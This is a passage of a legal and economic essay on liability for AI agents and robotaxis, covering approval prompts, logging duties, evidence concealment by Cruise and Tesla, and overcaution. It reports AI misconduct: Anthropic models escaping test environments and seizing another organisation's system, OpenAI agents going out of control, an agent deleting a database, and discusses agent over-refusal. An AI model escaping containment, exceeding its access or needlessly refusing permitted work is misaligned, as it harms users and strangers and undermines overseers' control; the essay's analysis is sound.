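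Approval rates alone can't show whether users are really checking requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a careful user approves 99.9% of requests and a user who never reads them approves 100%. The time users spend on each decision is better evidence, because someone who takes two seconds over a request that takes 20 seconds to read is not checking it. A developer could also insert harmless test requests that a careful user would refuse, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Refusing 45 out of 50 test requests would show that the prompts work, while refusing only two would show that they mostly produce a record of consent.

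A useful approval prompt explains in plain language what will happen and whether the user can undo it. It appears mainly before steps that are costly or irreversible, and it lets the user refuse one step without abandoning the whole task.

The host of an agent can measure all of this across its users. If it finds that people approve deletions in two seconds, it has been warned that they aren't supervising the agent, much as the June alert warned OpenAI. It could then let software clear the routine requests and ask the user only about the dangerous ones. OpenAI tested its automated reviewer on some of the agents' actions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. A host that keeps relying on prompts its users don't read should struggle to persuade a court that the user was in control.

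## Would it lead companies to keep better records?

OpenAI's June alert, or the two seconds a user spends on an approval prompt, can influence a court only if someone recorded it, usually the company being sued. A log (a timestamped record of what a system did) helps the company find faults and defeat mistaken claims. It can also prove a true claim that the victim could not have proved without it.

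Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year each claim that a developer's agent cost them $50,000. The agent did harm 60 of them, and the other 40 are mistaken. Without logs, only 20 of the 60 can prove their claims from other evidence, while five of the 40 win in error. With full logs, which cost $200,000 a year, every claim is decided correctly, and engineers can use the logs to help fix faults that would have caused 15 of the 60 failures.

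| Records | Failures | Successful claims | Damages | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 45 | 45 | $2.25 million | $2.45 million |
| No logs; victims must prove their claims | 60 | 25 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| No logs; courts presume the agent did it | 60 | 100 | $5 million | $5 million |

The logs prevent $750,000 of harm for $200,000, so the company ought to keep them. But keeping them would add $1.2 million to its costs, because many more victims could prove their claims. If courts held missing logs against the company, it would save $2.55 million by keeping them. Courts wouldn't have to do this every time, because logging breaks even once the company expects to lose 49 of the 100 claims it would face without logs.

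A company has less reason to avoid keeping logs when other people hold good evidence. If victims could prove 50 of the 60 true claims unaided, the company would want logs to defend itself. A road accident leaves witnesses, wreckage and footage from other drivers' cameras, but a hotel guest may find only that her reservation is gone. Strict liability would spare her from proving carelessness, but she would still have to prove whose agent cancelled her booking.

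### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had a video of all this. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff meant to play the full video and let the regulators draw their own conclusions. A bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

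California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. The fines came afterwards:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for the incomplete reports
- $500,000 in a federal criminal case, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years

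In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service, which never returned to carrying passengers without a driver.

The fines total about $2.1 million, and Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Changing Lanes calls the state fine and the settlement trivial and blames the company's collapse on its lack of candour with the DMV. Had Cruise been candid, it would probably have kept its permits for longer, but it might still have failed, since General Motors had already lost more than $10 billion on it over eight years.

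Cruise's heaviest penalty for concealing an incident was losing its service, which required a permit. AI developers generally don't need a permit to run an agent, so they don't face an equivalent penalty. A developer that hides an incident still risks fines and lawsuits, but those cost Cruise far less than losing its service did.

### The data from George McGee's car

California's regulators had the full Cruise video within weeks. In the Benavides case, the victims' lawyers needed more than five years to get the equivalent data about Tesla's Autopilot.

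After a serious crash, a Tesla's computer sends the company a "snapshot" of what the car detected and did. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that marks each object the car recognised. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car sent its snapshot within moments of the crash in April 2019. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably also taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database.

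Two months later a Florida highway patrol investigator took the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data on it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the unit holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers by two identification numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the control units back from the highway patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching the unit on, but he objected because starting it could overwrite the data. Working from a copy, he found the snapshot within minutes, along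 with proof that Tesla had received it.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find data it had held all along, but she saw too little evidence that it had deliberately hidden the data or tried to destroy it. The trial was still three months away, and the plaintiffs now had everything they had requested. Tesla therefore only had to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing the data.

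Tesla's penalty was therefore smaller because the plaintiffs found the snapshot. If they had not found it, they would have had a stronger claim that the missing data had damaged their case, but no way to show that Tesla had ever received the data.

At trial, the data helped the plaintiffs argue that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. The video showed the car detecting the parked vehicle from about 170 feet and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, then planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. The plaintiffs also said that radar data placed the first detection at more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith used the same video to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and told jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" evidence that helped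 its case.

The dispute also let the plaintiffs portray Tesla as a company that concealed things. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that this probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla evidently agreed, since it complained of "highly prejudicial but irrelevant evidence" when it requested a new trial (Fortune, 2025). Nobody can say how much of the $200 million in punitive damages came from the missing snapshot, but the jury could hardly ignore it, and it may have cost Tesla far more in damages than the sanction Bloom ordered.

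### What companies have to record

Rules that require companies to keep records before anyone sues give them less freedom to decide what evidence will exist. Such rules cover automated cars in some detail and AI agents hardly at all.

| Rule | What it covers | How long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash reporting | Reports of crashes involving automated driving | Deadline of five days for serious crashes; monthly reports for minor ones | NHTSA; the public sees a version that companies can redact |
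| California's recorder rule | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years after the collision | No direct right for victims, who can request it in a lawsuit |
| Germany's rule for driverless vehicles | Position, speed, software status, remote commands and other data, including during accidents and near misses | The federal authority must delete its copy within three years after the vehicle leaves service | The federal authority; people who need the data for an accident claim |
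| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of events in high-risk AI systems | At least six months | Regulators on request |

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but doesn't require them to install recorders. A crash counts as serious if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, or the car hits a pedestrian. How much the public learns depends on the company. Changing Lanes found that Tesla had redacted the descriptions of all 15 crashes it had reported for its Austin robotaxis by mid-March 2026, while the other major companies published theirs.

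California's minimum recording requirement covers only the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder that stored nothing more would have shown the Cruise car hitting the pedestrian but not dragging her afterward, which is the part Cruise failed to disclose. Germany requires a broader set of data, including the commands that remote staff send to the car. German victims can also request the data directly from the car's holder, though they seldom need to prove how the car behaved because the holder is strictly liable.

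Germany has a separate rule for cars whose driver may have to take over. The car must record when control passes between the system and the driver, and when the system prompts the driver to take over. The record is kept for six months, or for three years after an accident. Most disputes about such cars concern whether the driver or the system was in control.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a logging rule for agents. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems will each have to keep the logs they control. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. A hotel-booking agent would normally fall into neither group. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful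 general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but a company can do so without recording every step an agent takes.

### When evidence is missing

Spoliation is the destruction of evidence, or the failure to preserve it for someone else's lawsuit. *Schmidt v. Shifflett* (2019), for example, concerned data from the phone of a driver who had been in a crash. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence starts when a company should expect a lawsuit. The duty "[does] not demand perfection", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016).

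If a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data, and nobody can recover or replace what was lost, the court can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. Severe sanctions require proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable to the company (an "adverse inference") or end the case in the victim's favour. In *Eric Collins v. AutoZone, Inc., et al*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that AutoZone had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but limited the sanction because she found no such intent.

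Intent is hard to prove against a large company because an automatic deletion schedule or a failed search can look like an accident, and often is one. Repeated failures make intent easier to prove. In another Florida case, over a 2021 crash that killed two people in a Tesla, the company told the court it had already handed over its reports on tests that simulated impacts to the underside of its cars. It then produced 8,100 pages of those reports in March 2025, five days before a deposition, and another 123,000 pages of testing documents in July. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Judge Michael Robinson found Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of his orders. He ordered it to pay the families' costs and warned of an adverse inference if the violations continued. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending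 Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that one family has asked for sanctions that would end the case.

These rules have a larger gap, because they protect only records that exist. In a 2023 copyright case summarised by the law firm Sidley, a plaintiff sought sanctions against a media company that had not recorded its livestreams after learning that a lawsuit was coming. The judge refused because the duty to preserve evidence did not require the company to create it. A developer therefore risks a sanction if it deletes its agent's logs after a complaint, but may risk nothing if it never switched logging on. In the example, a developer that never kept logs pays $1.25 million instead of $2.45 million.

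The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
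- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would otherwise face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link only has to show that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything.

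Missing logs could count against a company in two of these ways. Under the directive's preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging breaks a mandatory safety rule. The law doesn't require logging for an ordinary booking agent, but the claimant could argue that missing logs make her case excessively difficult to prove. It is uncertain whether courts will accept that argument, because the provision is mainly about scientific and technical complexity.

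### What an agent's log would contain

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI*, which would have courts classify the harmful step in an agent's work, depends on a record of every step. He proposes a duty of "forensic logging" for whichever developer or deployer controls the recording. If an agent cancelled a stranger's hotel reservation, a log of the kind he describes would need to include:

- the user's instructions, to show whether she asked for a room or told the agent to get one by any means
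- the agent's outputs and any intermediate reasoning, to show how it connected the cancellation with her goal
- each use of a tool, such as a request to the booking site, with the exact time
- the permissions she had granted and any later changes to them
- each request for approval, what it told her and how she answered
- the state of the system, including which model was running and any switch between models
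- each check of whether the agent was still pursuing her goal

The evidence will often be scattered across settings files, scheduled tasks and other companies' servers. When agents delegate work to one another, the log also has to show which agent gave which instruction. The written reasoning deserves less weight than the rest, because a model's explanation of a step may not match what produced it. The booking site's own records, by contrast, can confirm whether the request was made.

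Yao also wants the log to be tamper-evident. One common method gives every entry a short code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later code too. If the company regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider, it cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. This protects existing entries, but it can't show that the company recorded everything.

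Yao acknowledges that the party most likely to be liable has a conflict of interest because it also controls the main evidence. He would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, draw an adverse inference, or make the company disprove the claim. Unlike the American rule on spoliation, these measures would apply to a developer that never recorded anything. They resemble the third row of the example, where logging is the cheaper choice.

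A presumption that the company could never rebut would go too far, because some logs disappear in ordinary technical failures and a small firm may not know in advance which events will matter. Courts could apply the presumption only when records are missing from a published minimum set, such as records of tool use, permissions and approvals. Companies would then know what to keep, and claimants would not have to prove why a record was missing.

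### When the logs contain other people's lives

A complete agent log could include the user's emails, travel plans and bank details, and messages from people who never agreed to use the agent. People with no connection to any accident may demand the log once it exists.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep conversations that millions of people believed they had removed. The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

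OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep those it had already saved. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

A developer could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to keep data. Short retention protects users from hackers, curious employees and lawyers. But it also suits a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive matters more.

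Record-keeping rules for cars limit the loss of privacy by concentrating on collisions and near misses. That works because a car's sensors can usually detect a collision, but an agent may harm a stranger without producing any signal. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a developer that deleted all its records after 30 days would have had none left to examine.

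A better compromise would be for the developer to keep the log's record of actions, permissions and approvals for several years, but delete the text of emails and documents after a few months unless someone complained. The first part takes little space and usually shows who did what. Deleting the text would still lose some evidence, particularly in defamation cases, where the dispute is about the wording. But the developer could no longer cite users' privacy as a reason to discard the record of its agent's actions.

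### OpenAI's answer to California

Good logs are little use to the public if the company won't show them to investigators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, 2026, seeking more detail about the security of its models and the risks they pose. Alabama had announced its own subpoena in August.

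When California sued seven weeks later, it accused OpenAI of "thwarting" the investigation. The California Attorney General alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's account, OpenAI supplied some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state alleges repeated obstruction.

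OpenAI disputes that description. Smalley quotes a statement in which the company said it had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and created a framework for disclosing further cases. No court has yet decided who is right. OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, since a full account of a break-in can expose a victim's data or an unfixed software flaw.

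Those reasons could justify redactions or a confidentiality order, but they don't explain a refusal to list the incidents. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, so it must have some record of those incidents. Even a bare list of each incident's date, duration and affected system would let investigators see whether most of them were trivial, and OpenAI would benefit from showing that if they were.

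## Would it make agents too cautious?

A developer can also reduce the damages it owes by training the agent to take fewer risks. An agent behaves conservatively if it refuses a task, asks the user before a risky step, prefers a step it can undo, or stops and hands the task back. A robotaxi can similarly slow down, avoid a difficult road, wait for advice from remote staff, or pull over.

This behaviour prevents some accidents, but users wait longer or don't get what they wanted, and other drivers may be stuck behind a stationary robotaxi. Caution is excessive when these drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents.

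### Act, ask or refuse

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user asks an agent to rearrange her company's bookings at a conference hotel. The task is worth $40 to her, and she pays the developer $1. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent will mistakenly cancel a stranger's event and cause $50,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $5. If the agent first shows her the planned changes and waits for approval, she will catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, but the interruption costs her $10 in time and delay. The developer pays for all the harm and has negligible running costs.

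| The agent's choice | Value to the user, before the fee | Expected harm | Gain to society | Developer's profit at a $1 fee | Developer's profit at a $6 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $40 | $5 | $35 | –$4 | $1 |
| Ask first | $30 | $0.50 | $29.50 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Society gains most if the agent simply acts, but at a $1 fee the developer loses $4 each time. Acting is worthwhile for society when the task's value exceeds the expected harm, but for the developer only when the fee does, and the fee is usually much lower than the value.

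Raising the fee to $6 makes acting profitable. The developer keeps $1 after expected damages, and the user is still $34 better off. But the higher fee doesn't stop the developer from asking too often, because asking saves the developer $4.50 in expected damages while the user bears the $10 cost of the interruption. Competition can correct this if users can compare agents. A rival that asks first could charge $1.50 and make the same $1 profit, but its customer would be only $28.50 better off. If the interruption cost the customer $2 instead of $10, asking first would be better for society too.

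Under a negligence rule, the developer would have less reason to make the agent refuse tasks or ask for approval if it expected a court to find that acting without approval was reasonable.

### When a higher fee doesn't work

Many users pay a flat subscription. If this user pays $20 a month for unlimited tasks, each extra task of this kind adds $5 to the developer's expected damages and no revenue. Four such tasks in a month bring the expected damages to $20, which equals her entire fee. The developer will want to refuse these tasks or charge extra for them.

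The developer can charge extra for risky tasks only if it knows which ones they are. Suppose nine tasks in ten carry an expected harm of $1 and the tenth carries $41, but the developer can't tell them apart. The average is still $5, so it charges $6 for everything. A user whose safe task is worth $4 won't pay that, even though its expected harm is only $1. A user whose dangerous task is worth $40 will pay, even though its expected harm is $41. If three of the nine safe users leave, the average harm rises to about $6.70, so the developer has to raise the fee.

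The developer may not know the average either. If the chance of a $50,000 mistake could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is between 50 cents and $50. The agent should act without asking if the figure is 50 cents, but if it is $50, the agent should ask first, which would cut the expected harm to $5. A developer with a new agent and no claims history can't tell which figure is right, or what fee would cover its damages. It might refuse such tasks until it had learned more, but it would learn little about them without letting the agent do them.

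### Paying for harm but not for delay

Liability makes these problems worse because it is one-sided. A developer may owe $50,000 if its agent cancels a stranger's event, but if the agent refuses to help a stranded traveller find a room, the developer normally loses only its fee. Its terms of service usually protect it from a claim by the traveller, and anyone else who would have benefited has no claim.

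Stopping halfway is riskier for the developer than never starting. An agent that cancels a traveller's flight and then stops before booking a new one leaves her worse off than if it had done nothing, and gives her a better argument for compensation. A developer worried about such claims might have the agent refuse doubtful tasks at the outset.

A robotaxi already on the road can't refuse as easily, because stopping in traffic delays other people. Bryant Walker Smith, a co-author of *Regulating Robotaxis*, has long wanted the industry's definition of a safe fallback to exclude some kinds of stop. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if a car pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs in Level 3, the class of cars that still need a human ready to take over.

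### The San Francisco blackout

He was writing about December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told its state regulator in a filing that from about 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

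Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have mistaken stops for cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Some of the cars obstructed emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, describes three incidents from fire department records. One Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a third before more crews could get in. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly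 on hold. The city cautioned that it could not easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that an update would let its cars "navigate more decisively" during outages. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He blamed how the company managed its operations, not the driving software. Asking for help is sensible when a single car reaches a dark junction, but it fails when hundreds of cars ask at once. A company that hosts AI agents could have the same problem if a popular website broke down and thousands of agents paused to ask for instructions.

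Liability may have encouraged Waymo's design, since a crash at a dark junction leads to a claim and a delay usually doesn't. But Waymo doesn't mention lawsuits in its explanations, and a company that can lose its permit after a bad crash has reason to be careful even if nobody can sue it.

### Who paid for the delays

According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's representatives apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the company had updated its cars and improved its staffing for major incidents. They would not commit to connecting Waymo's software to the city's alerts about areas to avoid. Nobody appears to have made Waymo pay for what happened during the blackout. A patient in the delayed ambulance would have to prove that the 40 minutes made her condition worse, and most people stuck in traffic lost only time.

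The city does fine Waymo for illegal parking. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) counts 8,309 tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. An illegally parked robotaxi therefore seems to have cost Waymo more in fines than one that held up an ambulance. In his post on the traffic jams, Smith describes emergency crews in San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles.

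The problem continued in 2026. On March 1, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. On July 4, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and the mayor asked the state to require companies to show they can handle major events, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reported. That month the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, points out that human drivers can be fined or jailed for such interference. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the agency would punish companies.

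Since July, California police have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its car blocks a junction (Greenberg Traurig). Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that even a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", but that keeping score might be enough to change its behaviour. That seems plausible if regulators use the score when they decide on permits. So far the blackout hasn't stopped Waymo from growing. In August, one of its two state regulators approved its passenger safety plan for a larger service area (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

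### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo had started making its cars less timid well before the blackout. SFist (2025) reported in June that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. On December 2, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described cars that changed lanes in a tunnel and pulled away from a four-way stop alongside another car to avoid waiting their turn. Police in San Bruno had stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

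Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. For example, the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. One regular passenger, who was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now does so without hesitation.

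Waymo was already liable for crashes when it made these changes, so liability did not stop it from making its cars somewhat less cautious. Passengers notice when a car is too timid, and they can choose another taxi. They have less reason to care if the car holds up an ambulance. Market pressure is therefore a good remedy for caution that annoys customers, but a weak one when the caution harms strangers. The same should be true of AI agents, whose users will soon tire of needless questions.

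A robotaxi can also drive too assertively. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from all California freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Nobody has shown that the more assertive driving caused these incidents.

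Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so probably nobody could sue for damages, but the department could act on the danger alone. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other cities too, much as an AI agent might refuse a whole class of tasks. Its passengers will have slower journeys until it lifts the restrictions.

### When patients couldn't sue

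Medicine provides better evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes people too cautious. "Defensive medicine" means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued. It is hard to measure because nearly all patients can sue. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used an exception in the US military, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue over negligent care. Their family members at the same hospitals could sue, as could everyone treated at civilian hospitals.

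Soldiers tend to be younger and fitter than their families, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at what happened when hospitals on military bases closed and patients had to go elsewhere. Soldiers who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, while family members who made the same move already had it. If the soldiers' care became more intensive relative to their families' care, the right to sue is a likely reason.

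Researchers found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they attributed much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests and said the effect on American health spending was limited.

The result suggests that liability causes some wasteful caution, though perhaps not much. The 5% figure can't be applied directly to agents. An extra medical test is more like an agent asking for confirmation than refusing a task, and the study did not measure how often doctors turned patients away. It also compared negligence-based malpractice liability with no liability, so it can't show what strict liability would do. And a developer can make an agent more cautious for every user with one update, while doctors decide patient by patient.

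Patients can sue a doctor for skipping a useful test, so liability discourages some kinds of inaction in medicine. An AI developer that is liable for harm to strangers faces no similar penalty when its agent refuses to help a user, so excessive caution could be a bigger problem for agents than for doctors.

### Do agents refuse too often?

*OR-Bench*, a 2025 conference paper by Justin Cui and colleagues, collected thousands of requests that sound harmful but aren't, and tested how often various chatbots refused them. Chatbots that were better at rejecting harmful requests tended to reject more of the harmless ones. But the paper compared chatbots, not legal rules, so it provides no evidence that liability causes refusals. It also tested only answers to single requests, whereas an agent can ask a question or stop halfway through a task.

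The argument that liability would make agents too cautious seems to rest on economic reasoning and comparisons with other fields, not on measurements of agents. Most publicly reported incidents involve agents that were too bold, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. These reports are weak evidence of how common each problem is, because needless refusals, such as declining to book a hotel, don't make the news.

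A useful test would give agents a mix of safe and dangerous tasks and count three errors: refusing a safe task, asking a question when the answer could not prevent much harm, and taking a dangerous step. To link the results to liability, researchers would have to run the test where the law differs or has just changed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers one opportunity. If a developer's agents became more hesitant in Europe than in the United States once the directive applied, liability would be one possible cause, but European privacy and safety rules could also explain the difference. The comparison would miss the effect of liability if the developer released the same cautious agent everywhere.

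## How could companies avoid being the operator?

A developer can try to make someone else liable for its agents instead of making them more cautious. It can label an agent "supervised", license it to other companies, publish it for download, have a poorly funded subsidiary run it, or make business customers cover any claims. Most of these choices also change who watches the agent.

### Calling the agent "supervised"

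The easiest option is to label the system as supervised by its user. Tesla sells its most advanced driver-assistance system as "Full Self Driving (Supervised)", and the manual makes drivers responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, according to Changing Lanes. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin use an "Unsupervised" version, so there is no driver to hold responsible.

An AI developer could similarly tell customers to direct and check its agents. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). If courts agree, developers will want customers to give the instructions.

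The effect on oversight depends on who the supervisor is. Anthropic sells a version of Claude to financial advisers and says a human must still approve investment recommendations and messages to clients (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Advisers are trained to spot bad recommendations and have a professional duty to do so. Anthropic also recommends a plan with audit logs, which let the adviser's firm check what happened. It is much less believable that a customer is supervising an agent that can work inside its systems for days at a time (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company*). No employee will watch every step for that long, and a jury can take this into account, as the Benavides jury could with Tesla.

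### Letting someone else run it

Suppose a developer licenses its agent to a hotel chain, which runs it on its own servers. The chain can watch and stop the agent, and it knows its bookings better than the developer does. But it can't retrain the model, and the developer no longer sees the failures it would use to work out what to fix. The licence could require the chain to report failures and follow the developer's safety instructions.

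Those terms might make the developer liable again. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) describes a 1972 case in which a Washington court found enough evidence of control to hold Standard Oil responsible for an independent contractor's carelessness, largely because the company had given its contractors safety manuals. If giving safety advice counts as control, a developer that wants to avoid liability has a reason to give less.

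Sharing the work with a partner can make it unclear who is responsible, even when there is no customer. Almazora reports that four Anthropic models escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills with an outside partner, and an error had left the environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected. In a lawsuit, a developer and its testing partner could each blame the other for the open connection.

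Releasing a model for download ends the developer's oversight completely. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would keep the developer strictly liable for five years after release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. The bill counts harm as catastrophic only if it involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Such a law couldn't make a developer monitor copies it can't see, but it would give the developer a reason to test the model more thoroughly before release, or not to release it.

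Developers probably won't release their best models just to avoid lawsuits. They would lose the fees they charge for hosted use, and competitors could run the same model more cheaply.

### Sending the bill to customers

An indemnity from a business customer can shift the final cost to that customer, but the developer is still the operator. How much it shifts depends on the customer's wealth. If a hosted agent causes $5 million of harm while working for a travel agency with $200,000 in assets, the developer can recover at most $200,000 and has to pay the rest. If the customer is a large bank, the developer can recover everything and has little financial reason to fix the fault, unless the bank threatens to leave.

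Indemnities weaken a developer's incentives most when its customers are rich, though they harm poor customers most. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. It gives no examples, but OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers included an indemnity of this kind. The model bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer.

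### A subsidiary with little money

A developer could also create a subsidiary that owns almost nothing and have it run the agents. American law generally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate, so victims can usually collect only from the subsidiary's assets. An operator with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe is called "judgment-proof".

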